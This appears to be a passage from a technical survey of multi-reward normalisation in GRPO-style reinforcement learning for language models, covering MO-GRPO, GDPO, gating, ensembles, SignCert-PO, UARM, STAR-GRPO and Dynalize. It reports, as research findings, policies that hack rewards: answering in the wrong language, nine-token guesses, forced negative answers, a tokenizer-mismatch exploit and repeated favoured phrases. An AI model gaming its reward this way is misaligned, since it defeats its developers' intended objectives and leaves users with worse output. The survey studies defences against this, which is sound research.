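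The fluency scores have a standard deviation of 2.24 and the accuracy scores have one of 0.29, so the sum follows fluency almost exactly. GRPO gives the largest advantage to response 4, which is fluent but badly wrong. Mean-centred advantages have the same problem because they are proportional to GRPO's. A reward's influence depends on how much its scores vary between responses, not on the range of its scale, so a score out of 10 that was 7 for every response would have no influence.

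Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derived how strongly each reward correlates with GRPO's advantage. For reward i it is

(σᵢ² + Cᵢ) / (σᵢ × σ),

where σᵢ is the reward's standard deviation, σ is that of the sum, and Cᵢ adds up the reward's covariances with the other rewards. When the rewards are uncorrelated, this is just σᵢ/σ. Two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 would have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage. In the table, fluency has a correlation above 0.99 and accuracy one of −0.70. An update on this group therefore favours less accurate translations, even though accuracy is part of the reward.

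### MO-GRPO

The remedy proposed by Ichihara and colleagues is to standardise each reward within the group first and add the results afterwards:

A = (R₁ − mean of R₁) / (standard deviation of R₁) + … + (R_K − mean of R_K) / (standard deviation of R_K).

In the last row of the table, response 3, which is good on both measures, now has the largest advantage, and response 4 has a negative advantage.

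Their main theorem gives the correlation between each reward and this new advantage as

(1 + Zᵢ) / √(K + Y),

where Zᵢ is the sum of reward i's correlations with the other rewards and Y is the sum of all the Zᵢ. If the K rewards are uncorrelated, every one of them has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, whatever its spread. The theorem assumes a very large group, but the formula also holds in a small one if the correlations are those of the group itself. With two rewards Z₁ and Z₂ are always equal, so the two have the same influence even when they conflict. In the example both correlations are 0.34.

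With three or more rewards, normalising each one separately no longer guarantees equal influence. If two of three rewards are near copies of each other and the third is unrelated, each copy has a correlation of 0.89 with the advantage, while the third reward has a correlation of 0.45. A developer who adds a second reward model with the same biases as the first therefore doubles the weight of those biases.

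MO-GRPO is also invariant to positive affine rescaling: replacing a reward R with aR + b, for any positive a, leaves the advantages unchanged. GRPO on the sum lacks this property. If the accuracy score ran from 0 to 3 instead of 0 to 1, response 3 would overtake response 4 (8.7 against 8.6), even though the translations were the same. Developers who want one reward to count more under MO-GRPO have to apply the weight after standardisation, because standardisation cancels any weight applied before it.

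### Readable Japanese, written in English

The first test was an artificial problem with 50 possible actions and three rewards, with noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1. MO-GRPO improved all three rewards, while GRPO and the mean-centred version learned the two less noisy ones slowly or not at all. This result is weak evidence about exploitation, because all three rewards ranked the actions in the same order on average.

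The translation experiments are more informative. Ichihara and colleagues trained models of about 3 billion parameters to translate English into easily readable Japanese. The rewards were BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality, and jReadability, a readability score for Japanese text. GPT-4o-mini then compared each trained model's translations with those of its starting model, considering both accuracy and readability.

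| Starting model | Training | BLEURT | Readability | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| Llama | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Llama | Mean-centred | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| Llama | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |
| Sarashina | None | 0.66 | 0.70 | 50% |
| Sarashina | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina | Mean-centred | 0.67 | 0.73 | 68.4% |
| Sarashina | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |

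Readability varied more than BLEURT, and GRPO raised readability while lowering BLEURT. In one example, the Llama model trained with GRPO avoided difficult Japanese words by answering in English, and scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 on BLEURT. The MO-GRPO model answered in Japanese and scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 on BLEURT.

A similar problem occurred in translation into Chinese, with a different readability measure. The starting Llama model wrote 14.7 per cent of its translations in another language. GRPO raised this share to 68.7 per cent and mean-centred training raised it to 70.7 per cent, while MO-GRPO lowered it to 5.6 per cent. MO-GRPO helped because it gave BLEURT, which penalised these answers, enough influence to affect training. It could not detect that the readability score was wrong for English text.

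Ichihara and colleagues also tried to fix the readability score itself by adding a large penalty for any answer not in Chinese. GRPO's rate of non-Chinese output fell to 1.2 per cent, and its win rate rose from 33.2 to 71.5 per cent. MO-GRPO reached 74.0 per cent with the same penalty, so the choice of normalisation made little difference once this error was fixed.

Another check suggests that the group-by-group calculation is not essential either. The researchers measured each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on older translation data, and used those fixed values throughout training. This version showed no exploitation and did only slightly worse than MO-GRPO. They concluded that the important thing is to give each reward a reasonable scale. Fixed values can become unsuitable when the data changes, though. The Llama model's average readability was 0.43 on news and 0.74 on social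 media posts, so values measured on one would suit the other badly.

The win rates come from one automatic judge. On Japanese with a Qwen model, MO-GRPO won 88.8 per cent of comparisons with the starting model, although BLEURT stayed at 0.67 and readability rose only from 0.66 to 0.67. The judge's verdicts must have depended on something that neither reward measured.

### GDPO and the collapse of reward combinations

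Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, arrived at nearly the same rule from a different complaint. They consider two right-or-wrong rewards, such as correctness and format, and a group of two responses. If one response satisfies neither reward and the other satisfies one, the totals are 0 and 1. If the other satisfies both, the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −1 and +1 in either case, because the size of the gap cancels. Standardising each reward separately gives −1 and +1 in the first case and −2 and +2 in the second. (Liu and colleagues use a slightly different standard deviation, so their values are smaller by a factor of 0.71.)

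Standardising each reward separately can also distinguish responses with the same total reward. Suppose one response in four is correct but long, two are short but wrong, and the last is long and wrong. When GRPO standardises the summed reward, the first three get the same advantage, +0.58. When it standardises each reward before summing, the correct response gets +0.73 and the short ones get +0.42 each, because correctness is rarer than shortness in this group.

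However, one of the paper's own examples doesn't produce the non-zero advantages that Liu and colleagues expect. Three responses score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other, so every total is 1 and GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. Liu and colleagues' method also gives zero. The second reward is always 1 minus the first, so the two standardised rewards are exact opposites and cancel when added with equal weight.

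GDPO's last step subtracts the mean of the summed advantages over the whole batch and divides by their standard deviation. The advantages in every group add up to zero, so the mean is already zero and the step only divides them all by one number. This keeps their size steady as a developer adds rewards, and some runs failed to converge without it. It does not change the balance between rewards, so GDPO and MO-GRPO share whatever strengths and weaknesses that balance has.

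The first experiment trained small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, using a correctness reward that ranged from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. The reported results are averages over five runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| Mean-centred | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

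Variance dominance alone cannot explain why the mean-centred version completely failed to learn the format, because GRPO weights the two rewards in the same proportions as that version within each group. A likely reason is that many groups tied on correctness and differed only in format. GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges those small differences, as it did with the shaped rewards that ruined agent training, but here the format was worth learning.

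The mathematics experiments used two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table gives results on AIME, a competition for strong school students.

| Starting model | Accuracy: start / GRPO / GDPO | Answers over the limit: start / GRPO / GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8 / 23.1 / 29.4% | 91.5 / 10.8 / 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4 / 50.2 / 53.1% | 85.6 / 2.1 / 0.2% |
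| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7 / 54.6 / 56.9% | 71.3 / 2.5 / 0.1% |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both measures, but neither method matched the starting models' accuracy. Under both methods, the smallest model learned to satisfy the length limit within about 100 steps, and its correctness fell as it did so. It then recovered more of that correctness under GDPO than under GRPO. Separate normalisation thus reduced the conflict between the two rewards, but the policy still learned the easier one first.

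Changing the weights did not reliably fix this. Liu and colleagues reduced the weight on length to 0.75 and then 0.5 with little effect, and the policy produced clearly more long answers only at 0.25. They had more success with a conditional reward, which gave credit for brevity only when the answer was also correct. On AIME, this raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 50.2 to 53.3 per cent with GRPO and from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent with GDPO, which took it above the starting model. The condition contributed more than the normalisation, but more answers exceeded the length limit (12.3 per cent with GDPO).

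Later papers have adopted GDPO, including *APE* (2026), which trains a model to rewrite image prompts using several scores from a vision-language model, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), which trains a search agent.

### When the easier reward wins

In October 2026, Li and colleagues argued that balancing rewards is not enough. They use "aggregation-induced drift" to describe training that raises the combined reward while performance on the main task falls, even though each reward may be sensible by itself. This drift counts as multi-reward hacking if every policy that maximises the combined reward has a lower true reward than some policy with a lower combined reward.

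The small model described earlier shows how this can happen even when the rewards have the same scale. In one version, a shortcut always earns the easy reward and earns the main reward 10 per cent of the time. Honest effort earns the main reward 91 per cent of the time and the easy one 10 per cent. The average total is 1.10 for the shortcut and 1.01 for honest effort, so the sum favours the shortcut. If the developer values the main reward nine times as much as the easy one (weights of 0.9 and 0.1), the true values are 0.19 for the shortcut and 0.83 for honest effort. A more accurate estimate of the advantage would therefore only help the policy learn the shortcut.

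Li and colleagues prove that training leads to the shortcut under any symmetric rule for combining the rewards, not just a plain sum, provided the rule gives credit for satisfying only one of them. A rule is symmetric if swapping the two rewards leaves the total unchanged. The proof does not cover MO-GRPO, which never computes a single combined reward. In their numerical calculations, MO-GRPO also moved to the shortcut in the version above. When they raised the chance of earning both rewards together from 10 to 20 per cent, MO-GRPO stayed with honest effort from the same starting point, while GRPO still moved to the shortcut. Separate normalisation can therefore help in this model, but the outcome depends on the starting policy and on how often both rewards are earned together.

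It did worse in their language-model experiments. They trained Qwen3 models on hard mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a second reward of 1 for something easier. In one setting, the easier task was to use fewer than 200 tokens. In the other, it was to give a negative number as the final answer, a deliberately flawed reward because only about 5 per cent of the problems had a negative answer. The table gives the share of test problems that the 4-billion-parameter model solved in at least one of four attempts.

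| Training | Solved, with brevity reward | Average length in tokens | Solved, with negative-answer reward | Negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 497 | 7.6% | 0.5% |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 63.4% | 3.9% |
| GRPO on the sum | 22.0% | 9 | 4.1% | 100% |
| GRPO, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 21.3% | 9 | 61.6% | 4.1% |
| Mean-centred, on the sum | 21.2% | 9 | 3.9% | 100% |
| MO-GRPO | 21.7% | 9 | 2.1% | 100% |
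| Trust-anchored gating | 58.1% | 175 | 63.2% | 4.1% |

With the brevity reward, the policies trained on the sum gave only a guess, in nine tokens. The untrained model scored even lower, probably because most of its answers reached the 512-token limit. With the negative-answer reward, the trained policies made nearly every answer negative. MO-GRPO did no better than ordinary GRPO with either reward. It also collapsed in programming tasks that rewarded fast code and with two Llama models, which solved fewer than 10 per cent of problems with the negative-answer reward. Li and colleagues did not test GDPO, but its extra step leaves the balance between rewards unchanged, so there is little reason to expect a different outcome.

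MO-GRPO can give an exploit more weight while it is still rare. Suppose two of eight answers are right and positive and earn one reward, one is wrong but negative and earns a second reward of equal size, and the other five earn nothing. GRPO on the summed rewards gives each of the three rewarded answers an advantage of +1.29. MO-GRPO gives +1.35 to each right answer and +2.07 to the negative one, because fewer answers earned that reward. The same extra weight on rare successes helps a policy learn a difficult skill, but MO-GRPO does not distinguish such a skill from an exploit.

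A smaller weight on the second reward was not a reliable defence. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 worked for the 4-billion-parameter model with the negative-answer reward but failed with the brevity reward. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, nearly all answers eventually became negative at every weight tested between 0.1 and 0.5. In groups with no correct answer, the weight cancels, as the coefficient did in the agent experiments.

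### Trust-anchored gating

The defence that Li and colleagues propose stops treating the rewards alike. It selects one as the anchor and pays for the others only when a response also satisfies the anchor. With one other reward, the formula is

R = R_anchor × (1 + λ × R_other) / (1 + λ).

They set λ to 1, so a wrong answer earns 0 whether it is short or long, a correct long answer earns 0.5, and a correct short answer earns 1. These rewards are half the sum of correctness and the conditional brevity reward that Liu and colleagues used, and GRPO removes the factor of one half when it divides by the group's standard deviation. The two remedies are therefore the same when each reward is either 0 or 1 and λ is 1.

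The new part is a way to select the anchor. Li and colleagues train a separate copy of the starting model on each reward for 300 steps, then measure how far each copy has moved from the starting model, using the per-token KL divergence on text the copy writes. The reward whose copy moved least becomes the anchor. They reason that an exploit is usually something the starting model would almost never write, so learning one moves the policy a long way. In their mathematics and programming experiments with Qwen3, the second reward moved the policy between 2.8 and 23 times as far as correctness did, so the method chose correctness every time.

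The gate prevented the collapse in both settings in the table. With the brevity reward, gated training produced answers 44 per cent shorter than correctness-only training did, but the share of problems solved was about 5 percentage points lower. In the negative-answer setting, the larger Llama model solved 93.6 per cent of problems with the gate, 92.6 per cent with correctness-only training and 7.5 per cent with MO-GRPO.

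All of this depends on an anchor that is hard to exploit. Correctness was measured by checking answers against a key or running tests. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small movement does not guarantee agreement with the true reward. A preference reward model would make a poor anchor, both because it can be exploited and because its scores have an arbitrary zero point, so multiplying a negative score by a bonus makes it more negative. To avoid this, a developer would have to choose a threshold above which a response counts as satisfactory, but a response that exploits the reward model and scores 8.0 would easily pass.

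### Equal influence for unequal rewards

Differences in the scale, difficulty and soundness of rewards can explain the conflicting results for MO-GRPO. In the translation experiments, BLEURT was a usable signal, but the readability reward outweighed it until standardisation restored its influence. In the mathematics experiments, both rewards already ranged from 0 to 1, so standardisation had no mismatch in scale to correct. However, one reward was much easier to earn than the other, and in the negative-answer setting it was also nearly worthless.

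Equal influence can make training worse when the reward with the smaller variance is the flawed one. Suppose that in the group of four translations the accuracy checker is faulty and response 4 is an excellent translation. GRPO on the sum would have reinforced response 4, since fluency outweighed the faulty accuracy score. MO-GRPO gives both rewards equal influence and so discourages the best response. Ichihara and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest weighting each standardised reward by priority or by confidence in it, but leave the choice of weights to later work.

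A reward can also vary little because the responses barely differ in what it measures. On a harmless cooking question, a safety score might vary only between 0.98 and 0.99. That variation would hardly matter in a sum with a helpfulness score, but after separate standardisation it counts as much as the differences in helpfulness, which is another case of the illusory advantage. Using a fixed standard deviation for each reward, as in the translation check, avoids this while still correcting for the rewards' different units.

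Only one of the experiments in these three papers trained on a preference reward model. Ichihara and colleagues paired RM-Mistral-7B, which tends to favour long answers, with a reward for staying close to the length of a reference answer. For the Qwen model, GRPO raised the preference score from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered the length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO barely changed either score, ending at 5.51 and 0.44, and results for Llama were similar. Ichihara and colleagues consider it correct to stay near the starting model when two rewards conflict. The result could equally mean that training achieved nothing, and we can't tell which explanation is right without an independent evaluation of answer quality.

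The length reward could counter a bias in the reward model because someone had already identified that bias and written a second score to offset it. With only one reward, MO-GRPO's formula is identical to GRPO's.

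## Treating the reward model's errors directly

A rule that rescales a single reward uses only the scores. Given the eight scores of the example group, it produces the same advantages whether the response that scored 8.0 is an exploit or the policy's best answer so far. The two cases call for opposite updates, so no function of the scores can be right in both. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *STAR-GRPO*. For any distribution of scores, they construct one case in which the scores are accurate and another in which they are inflated by a chosen amount. The observed scores are identical in both cases, so no test that uses only the scores can tell them apart.

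A developer can still use a bounded transform on the assumption that extreme scores are probably wrong. But this does nothing about an exploit that scores 2.3 in the example group, and it discards information when a response deserves its extreme score. Doing better requires evidence about where the reward model errs. The trust-anchored defence for several rewards takes that evidence from a reward that seems harder to exploit. When there is only one preference model, researchers have looked for evidence in disagreement between copies of the model, in the model's last layer, in a second assessment of each response and in the text of the responses.

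### Disagreement between reward models

A reward-model ensemble consists of several models that developers train on the same comparisons from different random starting points. Where the data determine a score well, the models should agree, so disagreement suggests an unreliable score. Coste and colleagues (2024), whose work Ono and colleagues summarise, studied policies that train on the lowest of the scores or on

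mean score − λ × standard deviation of the scores.

This second rule is called uncertainty-weighted optimisation (UWO). Suppose three models give the exploit 8.0, 3.0 and 1.0. The mean is 4.0 and the standard deviation is 2.94, so with λ = 1 the exploit's reward is 1.06, lower than that of nearly every honest response. If all three models give it 8.0, the standard deviation is zero and the reward stays at 8.0.

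Coste and colleagues found that ensembles reduced exploitation, but Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) found that policies still exploit features that every member of the ensemble overrates. That is a serious limit, because models trained on the same comparisons can learn the same misleading patterns from them. An ensemble also multiplies the cost of training and running the reward model. (In the PAR comparison of Fu and colleagues, averaging the weights of five reward models preserved a fairly high win rate, but that method does not measure disagreement.)

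### SignCert-PO and the sign of the advantage

Ono and colleagues use a single reward model to look for unreliable scores. They assume that exploitation often comes from advantages with the wrong sign, so their method, Sign-Certified Policy Optimization (SignCert-PO), measures how much the reward model would have to change to flip the sign of each response's advantage.

A typical reward model converts a response into a long list of numbers, its features h, and its last layer computes the score as w·h + b. The vector w holds one weight per feature, and w·h is the sum of the features multiplied by their weights. Writing h̄ for the average features of the group, the mean-centred advantage is

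A = w·(h − h̄).

If w changes by a small vector δ, the advantage changes by δ·(h − h̄). For a δ of a given length, this change is largest when δ points along h − h̄, and its size is then the length of δ times the length of h − h̄. The smallest change that can bring the advantage to zero therefore has length

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖,

where ‖h − h̄‖ is the distance of the response's features from the group mean. Ono and colleagues call Δ the certified sign-preservation radius.

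They then suppose that w could be wrong by as much as ε, and replace each advantage with the least favourable value that an error of that size allows:

adjusted A = (1 − ε/Δ) × A.

SignCert-PO halves an advantage whose radius is 2ε. If the radius is below ε, it multiplies the advantage by a negative factor, so the update pushes the response in the opposite direction to the one implied by the reward model's scores. The method sets ε in each batch so that a chosen share of the responses falls below it. The usual description, "down-weighting", therefore understates the effect. At the setting that worked best for the smallest model, SignCert-PO reversed 40 per cent of the advantages.

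Suppose the features of each honest response in the example group lie 6 units from the group mean, and ε is 0.15. The outcome depends on how far the exploit's features lie from that mean.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-centred | −1.4 | −1.2 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 | +5.6 |
| Adjusted, exploit at distance 40 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.7 | −0.4 |
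| Adjusted, exploit at distance 10 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.7 | +4.1 |

At a distance of 40, the exploit has a radius of 0.14 and the method corrects all five wrong signs in the group. At a distance of 10, the radius is 0.56 and training still strongly reinforces the exploit.

Since A is the product of w and h − h̄, the radius equals the length of w times the absolute cosine of the angle between those two vectors, and the size of the advantage cancels. An exploit whose features differ from the group's mainly in the direction that the reward model rewards therefore has close to the largest possible radius. SignCert-PO relies on the reward model most where the last layer is most decisive, so it misses errors there. Ensembles fail in a similar way when all their members share an error.

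### Gold-model tests of SignCert-PO

Ono and colleagues tested the method with the gold-model design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, using a proxy of the same size as the policy and eight responses per prompt. The gold model was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model for the smaller policies and GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger ones. The tasks were TL;DR summaries and AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions.

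The comparison included Dr. GRPO, which uses mean-centred advantages; UWO with three reward models; and two other defences, BSPO and AdvPO. BSPO keeps the policy close to responses that might have come from the model that generated the training data. AdvPO estimates the reward model's uncertainty from its features and training data, then trains the policy on a pessimistic reward. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the gold model preferred the policy's response to a reference response.

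| | TL;DR, Pythia 1B | TL;DR, Qwen 1.5B | TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | TL;DR, Qwen 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Dr. GRPO | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| UWO ensemble | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
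| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

On AlpacaFarm, training with mean-centred advantages left both policies worse than their starting models. SignCert-PO came first in five of the six settings and lost to BSPO by 12 points in the other. However, some of its leads are small, and several of the rival results come from single runs. Ono and colleagues wrote their own versions of BSPO and AdvPO because they found no public code, so their results may understate how well both methods perform.

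The ensemble did surprisingly badly with Pythia 1B, finishing below the starting model. One of the resulting summaries was mostly the word "help". The ensemble's members were smaller than the single proxy that the other methods used, but an ensemble of three full-size models did no better, at 5.9 per cent.

For Pythia 1B, Ono and colleagues also measured how often the proxy and the gold model ranked pairs of the policy's own responses the same way. Agreement fell towards 50 per cent, the level of chance, under Dr. GRPO and stayed around 60 per cent under SignCert-PO. Gemma-3-27B, a judge from a different model family, gave lower win rates but ranked the five training methods in the same order. Its win rates were 43.7 per cent for SignCert-PO and 13.3 per cent for Dr. GRPO.

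Much of the gap on Pythia 1B is due to when training stopped. Dr. GRPO peaked at 55.8 per cent before declining, and SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1 per cent. A developer who could stop each run at its peak would gain about 6 points from the method rather than 39, but the peak is hard to find without a gold model.

One control helps show whether a remedy needs information about where the reward model errs. It replaced the radius with the size of the advantage, ignoring the response's features. The adjustment then subtracts the same amount from the size of every advantage in the batch, and small advantages change sign. This rule uses only the scores, but it reached 54.3 per cent on Pythia 1B, compared with 21.0 for Dr. GRPO and 60.0 for the full method. The features therefore supplied about 6 points of the 39-point improvement.

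This weakens the case that only outside evidence can help, at least in this setting. The control is an unusual rescaling because it can give a response just above the group mean a lower advantage than one just below it. It is unclear why that should help so much. A stronger KL penalty does not fully explain it, since Ono and colleagues gave Dr. GRPO the best of six KL coefficients. SignCert-PO did not replace the penalty either, since the gold reward collapsed under both methods with a coefficient of 0.001.

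In Ono and colleagues' measurements, SignCert-PO mostly acted on responses near the group's average score. The size of the advantage varied a great deal between the responses with the lowest and highest weights, while the distance from the group mean in feature space varied little. Ono and colleagues suggest that exploits often lie far from other responses in feature space, which would give them small radii, but the measurements offer little support for this as the main mechanism.

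SignCert-PO also failed when the proxy was badly overfitted. With a proxy trained on 20 rounds of preference data, Dr. GRPO ended with a win rate of 64.1 per cent and SignCert-PO with between 43.0 and 56.1, depending on the share of responses below ε. The setting with the lowest win rate had the highest agreement between proxy and gold model, averaging 69 per cent compared with 60 for Dr. GRPO. Each figure comes from one run, but the result is evidence against the assumption that more accurate comparisons, and hence more accurate signs, lead to a better policy.

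SignCert-PO adds almost no running time, with each step taking about 7.5 seconds with or without it. It needs the reward model's features, which a commercial scoring service may not provide, and relies on them to reveal the model's mistakes. It also adds a setting to which results are sensitive, the share of responses below ε. On Pythia 1B, the win rate was 20.3 per cent when this share was 10 per cent and 60.0 per cent when it was 40 per cent. The researchers chose the share, like the settings of the other methods, using gold win rates on the evaluation prompts, but developers ordinarily have no gold model.

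### Weighting a score after or before normalisation

A developer who has a reliability weight for each score can apply it before or after normalisation. Applying it after normalisation shrinks the exploit's advantage, but the exploit's score of 8.0 has already raised the group mean to 2.4 and put every honest response below average. Applying it before normalisation also reduces the exploit's effect on the mean.

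Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling (UARM), which Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, proposed, applies the weight afterwards. Their reward model predicts a range of quantiles for a response's score. The median serves as the reward, and the width of an interval around it measures uncertainty. To calibrate the intervals, they choose a width that covers about 90 per cent of the true scores in a held-out set. They convert each width into a noise variance nᵢ² and estimate how much of the group's spread is real:

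s² = max(0, group variance − average of nᵢ²) + a small constant.

The advantage is then

A = s² / (s² + nᵢ²) × (rᵢ − group mean) / s.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 for the honest responses in the example group and 4 for the exploit. Then s² is about 2.59, and the exploit's advantage drops from 2.61 to 0.48. But the honest responses' advantages are now between −0.86 and −0.12, slightly further below zero than under group standardisation, because s is smaller than the standard deviation GRPO would have used. The group mean is still 2.4, so no advantage changes sign.

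The same problem appears in Pan and colleagues' own illustration, in which a concise, useful answer scores 8, a bloated one scores 20 and the group of four averages 9. GRPO gives the useful answer an advantage of −0.15 and the bloated one +1.66. UARM nearly removes the bloated answer's influence, but it still discourages the useful one.

UARM does have an advantage in near ties. When the noise is as large as the spread of the scores, s² is close to zero and the group has little effect, whereas GRPO would enlarge the trivial differences between the scores.

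Pan and colleagues tested whether narrow intervals indicate accurate scores. On the half of the test responses with the narrowest intervals, UARM predicted human or AI ratings better than the other uncertainty methods on three datasets. On UltraFeedback, it explained 79.4 per cent of the variance in ratings, compared with 77.0 for the best alternative and 63.2 for an ensemble. Pan and colleagues also claim that UARM reduces exploitation, but their main experiments do not train a policy, and they leave broader tests of policy training to future work.

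The extra computation is small once the reward model exists, but that model must be trained on numerical ratings, not only choices between pairs. The developer must also trust the intervals on responses unlike the training data. An interval's width depends on how much ratings varied for similar training responses, so the network may predict a narrow interval for an unfamiliar exploit. The coverage guarantee depends on new responses resembling the held-out set, and training the policy tends to make them differ.

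Tian and colleagues apply the weight before normalisation. Their method, STAR-GRPO, scores each response twice, once with the suspect reward and once with an anchor, a second assessment that should be harder to exploit in the same way. The weight stays at 1 unless the first score exceeds the anchor score by more than a set amount, beyond which it falls exponentially. In their medical experiment, where most scores lay between 0 and 1, the weight was 1 at a gap of 0.16, 0.49 at a gap of 0.2 and 0.07 at a gap of 0.3.

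The method uses these weights to compute an outlier-resistant centre for each group, and it measures spread once across the whole batch. It then caps the size of each advantage at the response's weight, so if every score in a group is suspect, the whole group's update shrinks. In the example group, a weight near zero for the exploit moves the centre to about 1.6, the middle of the honest scores. The three best honest responses then have positive advantages, while the exploit's advantage is close to zero, so the update does little to encourage or discourage it.

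Tian and colleagues prove how much the order of the steps matters when seven good responses have equal scores and an outlier with a weight of 0.01 scores higher. Weighting after GRPO's normalisation leaves each good response with an unwanted advantage of −0.38. With STAR-GRPO, the magnitude of that advantage is at most 0.0014.

In the medical experiment, Qwen3-4B was trained to answer health questions. GPT-4o-mini supplied the proxy reward by marking answers against a rubric, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite supplied the anchor by judging answers without a rubric. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not used in training, evaluated the results.

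| | GRPO | STAR-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 0.564 | 0.549 |
| Independent judge's score | 0.271 | 0.317 |
| Rubric criteria that only the proxy credited | 24.6% | 22.0% |

STAR-GRPO had a lower proxy reward and a higher independent score, as one would hope from a defence against exploitation, but the improvement in the last row is modest. STAR-GRPO also had information from a second judge, which GRPO lacked. Training on the average of the two judges' scores would show whether the gain requires the weighting or only the second judge. Neither scorer was a preference reward model.

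Tian and colleagues used a preference model in their other experiment, which tested an unusual flaw. The policy and the reward model divide text into tokens differently, and the attack passes the policy's token IDs directly to the reward model, so the reward model scores different text from what a user would read. A policy trained on that score raised it from −1.9 to 9.6, and its responses grew to the maximum length. STAR-GRPO instead trained on the score of the text a user would read, and that score rose from 3.1 to 4.9. Because the two policies trained on different scores, comparing them gives little evidence about the effect of the weighting. The average weight in the STAR-GRPO run never fell below 0.98.

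STAR-GRPO doubles the number of scoring calls and depends on an anchor with different errors. Tian and colleagues prove that if an exploit inflates both assessments equally, no test based on their difference can detect it better than guessing.

### Penalties written during training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, look for exploits in the text. Their method, Dynalize, has a language model read the policy's responses during training, describe bad habits that the reward model seems to favour, and write a penalty for each. The reward becomes

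r − 0.5 × (number of penalised habits in the response).

Every five steps, GLM 5.2, a large open model, reads 32 recent responses with their scores and is told which had positive advantages, so it can concentrate on habits that training is reinforcing. A habit must appear in at least two groups to be penalised, and a second check rejects penalties that overlap with existing ones. Each round adds at most one penalty. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then checks every training response against the current list. A penalty leaves the list once the policy stops triggering it.

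Baldo and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 200 steps on two tasks, clinical counselling and creative writing, with 16 responses per prompt. For counselling, they used a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences, and for creative writing, one trained on human preferences between stories. They measured quality with MindEval, in which a judge rates simulated counselling conversations from 1 to 6, and with EQ-Bench Creative Writing, which scores stories from 0 to 100.

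| | Counselling, reward model only | Counselling, Dynalize | Writing, reward model only | Writing, Dynalize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best benchmark score | 3.69 | 3.92 | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Final benchmark score | 3.37 | 3.80 | 54.8 | 60.5 |
| Average proxy reward late in training | 1.00 | 0.92 | 12.19 | 10.93 |

The runs without penalties used mean-centred advantages, and their benchmark scores still fell while the proxy reward kept rising. Removing the division by the group's standard deviation was therefore not enough to prevent exploitation. With Dynalize, the scores still declined, but from a higher peak and by less.

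The exploited habits were mostly harmless in a single response and became damaging only through repetition. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60 per cent. By the end of training, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The habits also spread to the policy's private reasoning, which the reward model never scored. In creative writing, the share of reasoning passages that named the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1 to 59 per cent.

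A reward model that scores one response at a time cannot detect such repetition. Baldo and colleagues tested whether longer conversations would help, since the reward model's input would then include the policy's earlier replies. They trained on up to four replies per conversation with a simulated patient, but without penalties the benchmark score again rose and then fell.

Dynalize can only penalise habits that have already appeared, so replies beginning with "Okay" multiplied just as fast with it as without it until a penalty covered them. The fixed size of its penalties also limits their effect. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, deducting 0.5 from a response's score means it loses 62 per cent of comparisons with an otherwise equal response. That can be enough to discourage a habit that earns a small undeserved bonus, but the exploit in the example group would need 12 separate penalties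 before it scored below the best honest response.

GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties, played the patients and judged the benchmarks, so the results could favour Dynalize. But when Baldo and colleagues had two other models judge the same counselling conversations, Dynalize's lead at the end of training was at least as large. Dynalize gained most on natural, unformulaic communication, which is close to what many of the penalties require, but it also finished ahead on the other four benchmark criteria, including clinical accuracy and ethical conduct.

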